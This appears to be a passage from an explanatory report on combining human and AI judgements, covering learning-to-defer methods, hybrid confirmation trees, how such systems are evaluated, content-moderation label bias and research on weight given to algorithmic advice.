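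Even if agreement with the consensus is a good measure of reliability, the rule distinguishes poorly between judges. The weight of anyone who agrees more often than not drifts upwards until it reaches a fixed maximum. Someone who agrees 95% of the time and someone who agrees 60% of the time can both end up near that maximum, which makes the weighted vote close to a simple majority. Adding the AI also creates a feedback risk, which the paper acknowledges. The AI helps form the consensus used to measure everyone's reliability, so a person who correctly objects to the AI's mistakes may lose weight for it.

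### Tests with real human answers

Some related methods do combine AI with answers from real people. *Learning to Complement with Multiple Humans* (2023) built new benchmarks from datasets in which several people had labelled each image, including CIFAR-10 pictures, pathology images from the Chaoyang dataset and chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health. Its method, LECOMH, was more accurate than earlier ways of combining humans and AI with the same amount of human involvement. Of the combined methods tested, only LECOMH beat both the expert labellers and the AI-only methods on every dataset.

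This result shows synergy on several tasks, two of them medical, and is stronger evidence than a result with a synthetic expert. It also suggests that synergy is hard to achieve consistently, since every other combined method failed to reach it on at least one dataset. The same researchers designed the benchmarks and the winning method, so an independent test could be less favourable.

*Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts* (2025) describes a system that uses knowledge of the judges to decide whom to ask. The AI produces a prediction set, a short list of labels built to contain the correct one at a chosen rate, such as 95% of the time. The system then selects a group of experts to choose from the list. Selecting experts this way improved accuracy in simulations based on people's recorded answers to CIFAR-10H and ImageNet-16H. However, those people had not seen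 the short lists, so the simulations had to assume how they would choose from them.

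## When should a case go to one judge instead of being merged?

Merging needs the moderator's opinion on every post, including the many the detector would get right alone. Deferral can save most of the moderator's time. In an earlier example, following her on the 20% of posts where the detector was unsure raised accuracy from 90% to 94%. Her answers on the other posts never changed a decision, so the platform could have sent her only that 20%. The difficulty is choosing which posts to send.

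### Training a system to defer

The oldest approach counts each referral to a human as a fixed fraction of an error. If that fraction is 0.2, the detector decides alone whenever it is at least 80% confident. This rule ignores how accurate the human is. A moderator who doesn't read Portuguese would receive all the Portuguese posts that the detector was unsure about, and might do worse on them than the detector.

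In 2018, David Madras and co-workers replaced the fixed price with the human's own errors, in what *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (2023) calls the first learning-to-defer framework. The classifier gets one extra option, "pass to the human". If it answers, a wrong answer costs one point. If it passes the case on, a wrong answer from the human costs one point. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, write the average penalty as

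L(h, r) = E[ (1 − r(x)) × 1{h(x) ≠ y} + r(x) × 1{m ≠ y} ]

Here x is the case, y the correct label, h(x) the AI's label and m the human's. The function r(x) is 1 if the system defers to the human and 0 if it doesn't. Each 1{…} is 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over all cases. The penalty is lowest if the system defers whenever the human is at least as likely as the AI to be right on that kind of case.

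This penalty is hard to minimise directly, so Mozannar and Sontag train on a substitute. The network has one output for each label and one for deferral, and softmax turns them into shares that add up to 100%. The penalty for a case is

−log(share of the correct label) − 1{m = y} × log(share of "defer")

Every training case raises the share of the correct label, and cases that the human got right also raise the share of "defer". At test time, the network picks the option with the largest share. Mozannar and Sontag prove that with unlimited data and a flexible enough network, this training produces the best possible rule for deferring.

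Suppose that, among posts of a certain kind, 70% are hateful and the moderator judges 80% correctly. The ideal shares are 0.70/1.80 = 39% for "hateful", 0.30/1.80 = 17% for "harmless" and 0.80/1.80 = 44% for "defer". "Defer" has the largest share, so these posts go to the moderator. The designer can also include a penalty for using her time. If the penalty for each post she reads is 0.15 of an error, her 80% counts as only 65%, which is below 70%, so the detector decides these posts instead.

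To apply such a charge correctly, the platform needs a sound estimate of the moderator's accuracy. It can calculate one by dividing the "defer" share by the rest, which here gives 0.44/0.56, or about 80%. But Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, point out that the share can exceed one half. A share of 60% would give an estimated accuracy of 150%. In their test on CIFAR-10 with a synthetic expert, the estimate exceeded 100% for 39.4% of the images.

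Verma and Nalisnick's solution is to train each output on its own yes-or-no question, such as "is this post hateful?" or "would the moderator be right?", so that each answer is a probability between 0 and 1. The average gap between the expert's estimated and actual accuracy fell to 3.01 percentage points, from 7.58 when the earlier method's impossible values were capped at 100%. They report that overall accuracy was at least comparable. The drawback is that the label probabilities no longer have to add up to 100%. They also warn that the design may do worse when data is scarce or one class is rare, as hate speech usually is.

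A simpler alternative is to train the classifier as usual, train a second model to predict when the human will be right, and compare the two. Mozannar and Sontag object that the classifier then can't specialise. With joint training, a small model could ignore posts the moderator handles well and concentrate on the others. In their CIFAR-10 test with a synthetic expert, joint training gave 70.12% accuracy with 2,000 training images, against 62.33% for the simpler method. With the full training set, the average lead was about one percentage point. A platform that starts from a large pretrained model probably gains less from joint training.

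Some of the gain from joint training can also come from using more human time. In a test with crowd workers' recorded answers, joint training was right 96.29% of the time, the simpler method 95.09%, and the human alone 95.22%. Joint training deferred about 48% of the images to the human, while the simpler method deferred about 21%.

Deferral can also make a system less fair. Mozannar and Sontag measured how much more often harmless tweets in African-American English got flagged than other harmless tweets. The gap was 22.6 percentage points for the classifier and 3 points for a synthetic expert designed to be fair, but 44.9 points when the simpler deferral method combined them. This could happen if the expert mostly corrected wrongful flags on the other tweets. Their own method didn't reduce the gap significantly.

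Later papers, such as *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (2022) and *Learning to Defer to a Population* (2024), extend the method beyond a single expert.

### Letting people write the rules

In conditional delegation, people decide in advance where the AI may act alone. Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, tested the idea on toxic comments with 240 crowd workers. Most workers searched for a keyword, looked at how the model had labelled the comments containing it, and made the keyword a rule if the model seemed reliable on those comments. The system then reported a comment only if it contained a chosen keyword and the model also labelled it toxic. A control group wrote rules like those Reddit moderators use, which report every comment containing a chosen keyword.

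Delegating Wikipedia comments that contained the word "you" to the model worked well, because the model was good at telling personal attacks from ordinary uses of the word. "You" would not work as a keyword in an ordinary rule.

The main measure was precision, the share of reported comments that really are toxic. The workers' rules had higher precision than the model alone, both on Wikipedia comments, the source of its training data, and on Reddit comments, which it wasn't trained on. They also beat the ordinary keyword rules on Wikipedia, but not on Reddit. When the researchers scored each worker's rules as a set, workers who saw a list of the words the model relied on most did worse on Reddit than the control group. The list seems to have led them to a common swear word that is a good sign of an attack in Wikipedia comments but is often harmless on Reddit.

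The rules couldn't make up for a weak model. On Reddit, only 58% of the comments that the model rated at least 93% likely to be toxic were actually toxic. Lai and colleagues had once run a version on a Reddit forum, and the moderators asked them to shut it down because of the false alarms.

These numbers are now mainly of historical interest because the model was built on BERT, a language model from 2018. The study also assumed that comments outside the rules would get no action, so its precision figures don't measure how much toxic material the rules missed. The approach still has a clear advantage over a trained deferral system because a manager can read the rules and ask whoever wrote them to explain them.

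### Dividing the work by the AI's confidence

A platform can also defer without training a deferral system or writing rules, if the AI's confidence is good enough. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tried this at Google DeepMind on the task of rating whether sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's language model, were factually accurate. Their AI rater searched the web for evidence and gave a verdict, 50 times per sentence. The most common verdict became its answer, and the share of valid attempts that agreed with it became its confidence.

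On 1,918 sentences, the AI was right 87.7% of the time. Crowd workers were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote, with an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence. The researchers used the AI's answer when its confidence was above 62% and the human majority's answer otherwise. Humans therefore decided 280 sentences, about 15% of the total. On these, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the humans 71.3%, so overall accuracy rose to 89.3%. Dividing the sentences this way achieved synergy even though the humans were much weaker overall.

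It took an average of about 0.8 human ratings per sentence across the whole set. A single rater might have been nearly as good. In a later round, individual workers without help were right on 69.3% of the 280 sentences, which would give an overall accuracy of about 89.0% with only 0.15 ratings per sentence.

The researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured accuracy, so the gain of 1.6 points is probably somewhat too high. However, a range of thresholds below 74% gave higher accuracy than the AI alone, so the result doesn't depend on choosing exactly 62%.

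Jain and colleagues then tested nine kinds of AI help for the people rating the uncertain sentences. Only showing them the AI's search results and quoted evidence, without its reasoning or verdict, significantly improved accuracy. With this help and majority voting, the combined system reached 91.3%, though it mixes deferral with advice because the raters see material from the AI.

Practice may explain part of the extra two points, since people from earlier rounds could join again. By a later round, individual workers without help had improved from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set. The evidence no longer helped them, and the combined system reached 90.3% without it. A deferral system trained on the first round would have underestimated these workers. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) addresses changes in human skill, starting from the loss that Mozannar and Sontag introduced.

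### Calling a second human to break ties

The hybrid confirmation tree keeps a human involved in every decision. One person and an AI judge the case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, give formulas for its accuracy and cost when all errors are independent. If each human is right with probability p and the AI with probability q,

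accuracy = pq + p²(1 − q) + (1 − p)qp

human judgements per case = 2 − [pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)]

With the 90% detector and 80% moderators, this is the earlier majority vote of three, which was right on 92.8% of posts. It needs 1.26 human judgements per post on average. If three moderators voted without the detector, and the third read only the posts on which the first two disagreed, they would be right on 89.6% of posts and need 2.32 judgements per post on average.

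Berger and colleagues applied the tree to recorded answers from six datasets and compared it with a majority vote of three humans:

| Task | Cases | People | Gain over three humans (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin cancer, dermoscope images | 100 | 157 | 10.4 |
| Skin cancer, other photographs | 100 | 145 | 8.5 |
| Deepfake videos | 54 | 132 | 7.9 |
| Predicting criminal rearrest | 1,000 | 400 | 2.3 |
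| Hybrid Forecasting Competition | 52 | 111 | 10.4 |
| ForecastBench | 422 | 500 | 4.5 |

The tree also needed 28–44% fewer human judgements, but the AI alone was more accurate than the tree on all six datasets. The tree therefore achieved augmentation but not synergy, even though most of the models were fairly simple or old. For example, the ForecastBench model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, and the rearrest model used only a person's age and number of earlier crimes.

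The correlation between the human answers helps explain the result. In five of the six datasets, people's answers were more closely correlated with each other's than with the AI's. If their errors are independent, two moderators who are each right 80% of the time improve on any detector that is right less than about 94% of the time. If the second moderator is instead wrong on 40% of the posts that the first gets wrong, rather than 20%, and is still right on 80% overall, the correlation is only 0.25. But the tree's accuracy falls to 89.6%, slightly below the detector's 90%, because the second moderator too often agrees with the first when she wrongly disputes the detector's answer.

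The tree does let a platform control which mistakes it makes. If the detector is set to label posts hateful on slight evidence, either moderator's vote is almost enough to remove a post. If it rarely labels posts hateful, removal needs both moderators' votes. On every dataset, at least one setting caught more true cases and raised fewer false alarms than the three-human vote.

The people who gave the recorded answers were not breaking a tie, so the results may not apply if the second moderator knows that a post is disputed.

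### What deferral saves and what it misses

The example from the start of this section allows a direct comparison. Suppose the moderator reports her confidence, and she is certain and right on 60% of posts and guesses on the rest, so she is still right 80% of the time overall. Her errors are independent of the detector's, and she is just as accurate on the posts it finds hard.

| Arrangement | Accuracy | Human judgements per post |
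|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 90% | 0 |
| Defer the uncertain fifth | 94% | 0.2 |
| Merge on the uncertain fifth, using her confidence | 94.8% | 0.2 |
| Merge on all posts, using her bare votes | 94% | 1 |
| Merge on all posts, using her confidence | 96% | 1 |
| Hybrid confirmation tree | 92.8% | 1.26 |

If she gives only a yes or no, merging on every post takes five times as much of her time as deferral and gains nothing. Merging on every post is worthwhile only if her confidence is informative, and real people's confidence is much less reliable than hers is here. Human time also matters for Jie's comparison with learning to defer, where merging was more accurate but used the synthetic expert's answer on every image.

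Deferral and merging can also be combined. The platform can use the detector's confidence to decide which posts the moderator reads, then merge her answer with the detector's instead of giving hers all the weight. In the example, this adds 0.8 points without the moderator reading any more posts.

The main weakness of deferral is that humans never see the AI's confident mistakes. In the Google DeepMind test, the AI was wrong on about 236 sentences, and roughly 125 of those were above the confidence threshold, so even perfect human raters could not have corrected them. Merging judgements on every case can catch such mistakes, so it makes more sense where someone has to read every case anyway, as a doctor does.

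Merging and the confirmation tree both work best if people answer before they see the AI's opinion. Otherwise the AI's answer may count twice, once directly and once through the person it influenced. Deferral only requires the human to be more accurate than the AI on the deferred cases, even if their opinion isn't independent. This is why Jain and colleagues could show people the AI's evidence.

The arrangements also differ in who is accountable for a decision. Under deferral, nobody reads the posts that the AI keeps, so responsibility falls on whoever set the threshold or wrote the rules. Merging can produce a decision that the only person who read the post disagreed with, and she can hardly be held accountable for it. In the confirmation tree, at least one person has approved every outcome, which Berger and colleagues consider its main advantage where law or professional standards require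 human accountability. They suggest it for breast cancer screening, where European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each mammogram. An AI could replace one of them, and a second radiologist would read only the scans on which the AI and the first radiologist disagreed. A platform with millions of posts a day usually can't have a person judge each one.

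## How should a combined system be tested?

On all six datasets, the hybrid confirmation tree was more accurate than three human votes but less accurate than the AI alone, so whether it looks like a success depends on the comparison. A fair test includes several comparisons on the same cases, none of which were used to set the weights.

### Five comparisons

Suppose a moderator is right on 80% of posts and a detector is right on 90%, their errors are independent, and both answer only yes or no.

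| Comparison | Accuracy | What beating it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 80% | The AI has made her decisions worse |
| AI alone | 90% | She adds nothing to accuracy |
| Better of the two | 90% | Picking one judge would do as well |
| Fixed weights | 90% | A simple merging rule explains the gain |
| Perfect chooser | 98% | Nothing, since it is the upper limit |

The human side should have the same resources in every comparison. If the combined system uses three people's answers, the "human alone" condition should also use three people's answers.

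The third comparison matters when a test covers several tasks, though it seems redundant for a single one. Suppose the moderator is right on 80% of sports posts and 60% of political ones, while the detector is right on 60% of sports posts and 80% of political ones. Each averages 70%. A combination that is right on 75% of each kind beats both averages, but the moderator alone would have reached 80% on sports posts, and the detector alone would have reached 80% on political ones.

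Comparing a complicated method with fixed weights shows whether the added complexity is worthwhile. In Jie's CIFAR-10 test, for example, fixed weights accounted for nearly all of the gain over learning to defer.

The perfect chooser, often called an oracle, always picks whichever judge is right. Its accuracy is the AI's accuracy plus the share of cases that only the human gets right, which here is 90% + 8% = 98%. If that extra share is tiny, the choice of method hardly matters. This upper limit is too high, though, because it includes lucky guesses. If two people flip coins to answer yes-or-no questions, each is right half the time, and a perfect chooser between them would be right 75% of the time, which no real method could achieve. With the moderator and the detector, even ideal confidence ratings reach only 96%. The limit is strict only for yes-or-no questions, because combined numerical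 estimates can beat the chooser.

Testing every system on the same cases requires fewer labels. Suppose a combination is right on 92% of posts and the detector on 90%, and they give different answers on 10% of posts. About 1,000 shared posts are enough to make the two-point gap twice its standard error. If each system were tested on a separate set of posts, each set would need about 1,600.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* follows much of this design. The researchers fitted their methods on training questions, tested them on others, and kept two of the eight datasets out of training altogether. Across all the questions, only the human committee was right on 12.7% and only the Sonnet model on 15.5%, so a method that always picked the correct source when the two differed would have gained 12.7 points over the model. The methods they tested instead averaged 0.3 points below the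 better single source, across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, calibration method and human-model pairing. Even that average is probably too favourable, because for each combination the researchers counted the rule that did best on the test questions.

Confidence was a weak guide to correctness, which helps explain the failure. A right answer from Sonnet had higher stated confidence than a wrong one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The figure was 64% for human committees, with agreement among members as the measure of confidence.

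The 12.7 points may also overstate what people could add elsewhere. The researchers chose tasks on which a screening model was right less than 70% of the time, and they accepted datasets with up to 10% wrong labels. In some cases where only the humans seemed right, the label may have been wrong.

A gain in accuracy across the whole test set can also hide failures for particular groups of people, as Ferrario and colleagues point out. They add that the usual definition of synergy ignores both the size of the gain and the effort it takes. A platform would want to know, for example, whether a one-point gain took ten minutes of a moderator's time or an hour.

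### Eight patterns of right and wrong

Two systems with the same accuracy can go wrong in opposite ways. Campagner and colleagues therefore sort cases by whether the human's first answer, the AI's answer and the final decision were each right. This gives eight combinations, which they call reliance patterns and write as three digits, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong.

Suppose that, out of 100 posts in the 90/80 example, the final decision is right on 16 of the 18 that only the detector gets right and on 3 of the 8 that only the moderator gets right:

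| Pattern | Human | AI | Final decision | Posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | right | right | right | 72 |
| 110 | right | right | wrong | 0 |
| 011 | wrong | right | right | 16 |
| 010 | wrong | right | wrong | 2 |
| 101 | right | wrong | right | 3 |
| 100 | right | wrong | wrong | 5 |
| 001 | wrong | wrong | right | 0 |
| 000 | wrong | wrong | wrong | 2 |

The final decision is right on 91 posts, one more than the detector alone. If the moderator makes the final decision herself, the 5 posts in pattern 100 are cases of over-reliance and the 2 in pattern 010 are cases of under-reliance.

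More generally, let a be the share of the AI-only cases that the final decision gets right and h the share of the human-only cases. If it never departs from an answer both judges share, then

posts right = 72 + 18a + 8h

The combined system's score must exceed 90 to beat the detector. If the final decision keeps 90% of the cases that only the AI gets right, it must also keep over 22.5% of those that only the human gets right, and if it keeps only 70% of the AI-only cases, it must keep over 67.5% of the human-only ones. If it keeps less than about 56% of the AI-only cases, synergy is impossible even if the moderator never gives up a correct answer of their own.

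Campagner and colleagues prove that, as long as the final decision always follows an answer both judges share, synergy requires two conditions and is certain if both hold:

- Human correction: pattern 101 is more common than 010. When the final decision sides with the human against the AI, it is usually right.
- Algorithmic correction: pattern 011 is more common than 100. When it sides with the AI against the human, it is usually right.

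In the table, 3 is 1 more than 2, which is the gain over the detector, and 16 is 11 more than 5, which is the gain over the moderator. If the AI is already more accurate than the human, human correction is enough on its own, because any combined system that beats the AI also beats the human.

The conditions follow from simple counting, so they can't predict whether a new system will work, but they do show where a system loses cases. They also show how fragile a claim of synergy can be. The final decision differs from the detector's answer on only 5 posts out of 100, so the claim depends entirely on whether those 5 are labelled correctly.

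### Was there a dominance trap?

Campagner and colleagues applied the patterns to seven clinical studies. In each, clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision. The last two columns below, based on the paper's counts, show how often the final decision was right when only the clinician had been right at first, and when only the AI had been.

| Study | Clinician | AI | Final | Kept, only clinician right | Adopted, only AI right |
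|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 91% | 16% |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 86% | 41% |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 85% | 37% |
| Endoscopy, inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 85% | 34% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 90% | 81% |
| Endoscopy, colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 78% | 34% |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 64% | 77% |

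Clinicians and AI achieved synergy in only the last three studies. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, and the clinicians failed to correct it. These four are the evidence for the dominance trap, the idea that a strong AI discourages people from correcting it.

Their own counts suggest that the main problem was under-reliance on the AI, not deference to it. In the four failures, clinicians kept 85–91% of the correct answers that the AI disputed, more than in two of the three successes. But they rarely switched when they were wrong and the AI was right. In the knee study, they kept a wrong answer 238 times when the AI was right. The clinician was right at first and the AI wrong in 223 cases, so even if clinicians had kept all of those answers, their final decisions would have been less accurate than the AI's. The same is true of the heart traces and the bleeding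 study.

Arithmetic also makes synergy harder when the AI is more accurate than the clinicians. The cases that only the AI gets right then outnumber those that only the clinicians get right, so clinicians with the same habits lose more correct answers. To show that a strong AI makes people worse at correcting its errors, researchers would have to vary the AI's accuracy on a single task. These seven studies can't show this because they differ in task, clinicians and AI.

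The colitis study shows that people don't have to rely on the AI well to achieve synergy. When the clinicians were wrong and the AI was right, they rejected its advice about twice as often as they accepted it. Even so, the clinicians with the AI were slightly more accurate than either alone. They started out more accurate than the AI, so rejecting its correct advice hurt their accuracy less.

The largest gain, in the X-ray study, is also the least certain. The study had only seven orthopaedists and 12 images. In about 9% of decisions, the doctor and the AI first agreed but the final answer was different, which suggests that some doctors changed their minds because they looked at the image again. A comparison group that looks twice without AI would separate the effect of a second look from the effect of the AI's advice. Five of the seven studies used a simulated AI, so they provide evidence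 about how clinicians react to advice, not about how good medical AI is.

### Why synthetic experts can flatter a method

Many tests of combined systems in image classification involve no people. In *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026), one synthetic expert initially labels two of six classes correctly and guesses at random on the rest. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) uses ten experts, each of which always labels a fixed set of classes correctly.

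Such experts make it easy for the system to assign pictures, because their accuracy depends on what the picture shows, which the system can detect. Suppose half the pictures show animals and half show vehicles, and a classifier is right on 90% of each. A synthetic expert is right on all the animals but only 10% of the vehicles, for an overall accuracy of 55%. A system that can tell animals from vehicles sends the animals to the expert and the vehicles to the classifier, and reaches 95%. A person who is right on 55% of pictures of every kind has the same average accuracy as the synthetic expert, but there is no group of pictures on which the system should prefer that person to the classifier.

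Random guessing also makes the expert's mistakes independent of the AI's, but real people's mistakes on ImageNet-16H were correlated with the AI's. A method tested on independent errors may therefore gain much less in practice.

CIFAR-10H replaces the invented errors with real ones. It contains about 50 people's labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, so it records which animals people confuse and which images they disagree about. People get about 95% of the images right, which leaves little room for improvement. They also never saw an AI's answer, so the dataset can test merging and deferral but not advice.

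A method can behave very differently with synthetic experts than with real annotators. In *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026) compared six ways of training a system to choose between its own classifier and several experts. One of these, designed by Verma and Nalisnick, makes a separate yes-or-no prediction for each label and each expert. With 16 synthetic experts on CIFAR-10, its classifier was right 85.9% of the time, and the result barely changed between runs. With ten real annotators on CIFAR-10H, the classifier's accuracy averaged 79.9% with a standard deviation of 20 points, so it must have been very low in some runs.

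The synthetic test did reveal a problem with another method, asymmetric softmax, that also appeared with real annotators. The accuracy of the method's classifier fell from 83.1% to 68.0% as the number of synthetic experts rose from 8 to 32, and from 89.0% to 47.0% as the number of real annotators rose from 5 to 20. The two results aren't fully comparable, because the researchers trained the whole network in the first test and only its last part in the second.

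Synthetic experts are useful for this kind of fault-finding because the researchers know the best possible decision. But synthetic experts can also make a new method look better than it is. Montreuil and colleagues designed four of their synthetic tests to expose specific weaknesses in rival methods, and their method did well on all four. Its lead on CIFAR-10H is better evidence because they did not design the annotators' mistakes.

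### When the right answer is a vote

Tests in content moderation use real human judges, but the ground truth is usually a vote among annotators who disagree. If three annotators are each right on 80% of posts and make their mistakes independently, their majority vote is right on 89.6%, so a moderator who never made a mistake would be marked wrong on about one post in ten. A detector trained on similar votes could score higher than that moderator by repeating the annotators' mistakes.

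Mozannar and Sontag ran their fairness test on a standard dataset for testing hate speech detection, the 24,783 tweets that Thomas Davidson and co-workers released in 2017. Davidson's team chose tweets containing words from a list of hate terms, and at least three crowd workers labelled each one as hateful, offensive but not hateful, or neither. The majority label was "hateful" for about 6% of tweets and "offensive" for 77%. This keyword selection makes accuracy on the dataset a poor guide to accuracy on a platform where most posts are harmless.

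The votes can also be wrong in a consistent direction. In 2019, Maarten Sap and colleagues found that annotators in several hate speech datasets gave higher toxicity ratings to tweets with features of African American English. Models trained on these datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets by African Americans as offensive. Annotators were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them its dialect.

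Wrong labels affect the weights as well as the scores. Suppose a moderator knows the dialect a post is written in and correctly clears it, but most annotators call it offensive. The platform's records will count her answer as an error. Any method that learns from past errors will reduce her weight, and a method that sets weights for each kind of post will reduce it most on the posts she understands best. More data won't fix this if the new labels come from the same kind of annotators.

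The problem persists in newer models. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) tested moderation models on slurs that members of the targeted group have reclaimed. Even models that were reasonably accurate at recognising reclaimed use still tended to treat it as hateful or toxic. One model, WildGuard, did not correctly identify any reclaimed uses in the comparison.

Expert labels are too expensive to collect for every post, but a platform needs them only for the posts where the combination and the AI decide differently, which were 5 in 100 in the earlier example. Only those posts determine whether the combination beats the AI. Asking people who know the relevant language or community to label them would improve the test more than another vote on posts that everyone agrees about. It would also help to report results separately for posts that divided the annotators and posts that did not.

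### Wrongful removals and missed posts

A wrongful removal and a missed hateful post lower accuracy by the same amount, but a platform may consider one worse than the other. This can change which judge is better. In the earlier example of 1,000 posts, the detector missed 20 more hateful posts than the moderator but wrongly removed 63 fewer harmless ones. The detector is more accurate, but the moderator is the better judge if a missed post is more than about 3.2 times as bad as a wrongful removal.

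The costs also determine when to remove a post. For a calibrated combined probability, the cheapest rule is to remove the post if

probability of hate > cost of wrongful removal / (cost of wrongful removal + cost of a miss)

The threshold is 25% if a miss is three times as bad as a wrongful removal, and 75% if the reverse is true. A test that fixes the threshold at 50% may therefore reject a system that would be the best for a particular platform. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) similarly criticises the usual measures of a language model's uncertainty for ignoring how serious moderation failures are. It proposes using the seriousness of those failures to decide which posts to send to human moderators.

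Priorities differ between platforms. Lai and colleagues argue that finding every toxic comment often matters less to volunteer moderators, because they have little time and false alarms waste it.

Recent tests of language models show that which system performs better can depend on the measure. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* compares models with Bluesky's deployed system, which combines automated and human labels. On random posts, the best model, Gemini 3.5, had a recall of 0.67, meaning it flagged 67% of unsafe posts, compared with 0.12 for Bluesky's system. But Bluesky's system had higher precision, the share of flagged posts that are unsafe, at 1.00 compared with 0.55. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.60 for Gemini 3.5 and 0.22 for Bluesky's system.

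The difference looks smaller when counted in posts. About 27 of the 1,000 random posts were unsafe. Gemini missed about 9 of them and wrongly flagged about 15 safe posts. Bluesky's system missed about 24 and wrongly flagged none. Both made about 24 errors, so the model is better only if a missed post is worse than a false alarm. The recall figures are also rough because so few posts were unsafe, with a standard error of about 9 points for the model. Human labels served as the ground truth, so there is no separate score for a human alone.

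Instructions also affect how a language model performs. Giving the models Bluesky's detailed rules roughly halved how often they flagged posts. A test score therefore applies to a model with a particular set of instructions, and the platform should test the combination it plans to use.

*AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025) does give a score for people. Six models checked 1,500 videos for content that advertisers might want to avoid. Professional reviewers had an F1 of 0.98 and cost $974. The two best models, both versions of Gemini 2.0, had 0.91 and cost $56 and $28. The human score is probably too high, because a senior colleague assessed a sample of the reviewers' own labels instead of labelling the videos afresh. The researchers also work for Zefr, a company that sells this kind of classification, and the models are now several generations old.

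More than half of the videos were risky, which makes the models look more precise than they would be on a platform. By the paper's figures, the more expensive Gemini wrongly flagged about 23% of the safe videos, and 84% of its flags were correct. If only 2.7% of videos were risky, as with the random Bluesky posts, only about 11% of its flags would be correct at the same error rates.

Levi and colleagues suggest using AI as a first filter, with people checking what it flags, but they did not test this. Their figures allow a rough estimate if human and AI errors are independent:

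| Arrangement | Risky videos missed | Safe videos flagged | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers alone | 25 | 16 | $974 |
| Gemini alone | 16 | 154 | $56 |
| Gemini, then reviewers | 41 | 4 | about $680 |

The filter would cut costs by about 30% and wrongful flags by three quarters, but it would miss more risky videos than either judge alone, because it flags a video only when both judges do. It would make 45 errors in total, slightly more than the reviewers' 41, so it would not achieve synergy in accuracy. An advertiser who mostly wants to avoid wrongful flags might still prefer it.

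## How do people weigh AI advice when they decide themselves?

When an AI only advises, its weight shows in how far the person moves towards its answer. The moderator who went from 30% to 45% after seeing the detector's 90%, for example, gave it a weight of 0.25. Researchers call this measure weight on advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose the manager who forecasts next week's appeals first estimates 1,300, then sees the model's estimate of 1,000 and settles on 1,240. He has moved 60 of the 300 appeals between the two estimates, so his weight on advice is 60/300, or 0.2. The measure is unreliable when the two estimates start close together. If the model had estimated 1,290 and he had settled on 1,280, his weight would be 2. Averages can also mislead, because an average of 0.5 may come from people who all move halfway to the AI's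 estimate, or from a group in which half copy it and half ignore it.

For yes-or-no questions, the nearest equivalent is how often people switch to the AI's answer when it differs from their own. In the knee MRI study, clinicians switched in only 16% of the cases where they were wrong and the AI was right.

The same weight can work well or badly, depending on who is more accurate. In the earlier case, the manager's errors have a spread of 200 appeals, the model's have a spread of 100, and the errors are independent. The best weight on the model's advice is 0.8, which gives a combined spread of 89. If the manager gives it only 0.2, the combined spread is 161, which is better than his own 200 but much worse than the 100 he would get by copying the model. If the manager had the spread of 100 and the model had 200, 0.2 would be the best weight, and the combined spread of 89 would be lower than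 either's alone.

### Aversion and appreciation

Algorithm aversion means giving advice less weight because it comes from an algorithm rather than a person, and algorithm appreciation means giving it more. Giving AI advice little weight doesn't by itself show aversion, because people also tend to discount advice from other people. A cleaner test is to give two groups the same estimate and tell one that it came from an algorithm and the other that it came from a person.

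Two well-known sets of experiments found opposite reactions to algorithmic advice. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts became less willing to rely on it, even if they had seen it outperform a human forecaster. In 2019, Jennifer Logg and colleagues found that people gave identical advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm. This preference weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Professionals with forecasting experience gave the algorithm less weight than lay people did, which reduced their accuracy.

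These results are compatible. Aversion is more likely when people have seen the algorithm make mistakes, have expertise of their own, or would have to give up their own judgement. Appreciation is more likely when lay people get a numerical estimate from an algorithm they haven't seen fail. Content moderators fit the conditions for aversion quite well, since they are professionals who see the detector's mistakes every day.

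Medicine seems to follow a similar pattern. epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that aversion to algorithmic advice appears in 75% of studies on the subject and is strongest among people with high expertise. Rajiva Gupta, a hospital physician, writes in the Hindustan Times article *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors* that experienced clinicians may dismiss AI while younger ones may accept it uncritically. This is one doctor's opinion, but it fits the experiments.

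An expert who is more accurate than an AI should give its advice less weight than a novice does, so doing this isn't necessarily a sign of bias. Experts give the advice too little weight when they overestimate their own accuracy. This overconfidence also affects people who check facts with AI help.

### What 106 experiments found

The meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 results from its 106 experiments. It used Hedges' g to compare tasks as different as spotting fake reviews and predicting house prices. Hedges' g is the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a slight correction for small samples. If scores on a test have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.64 is a gain of 6.4 points.

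| Combination compared with | Experiments | g |
|---|---|---|
| Human alone | All | +0.64 |
| Better of human and AI | All | −0.23 |
| Better of human and AI | Human stronger than AI | +0.46 |
| Better of human and AI | AI stronger than human | −0.54 |

On average, then, AI advice produced augmentation but not synergy.

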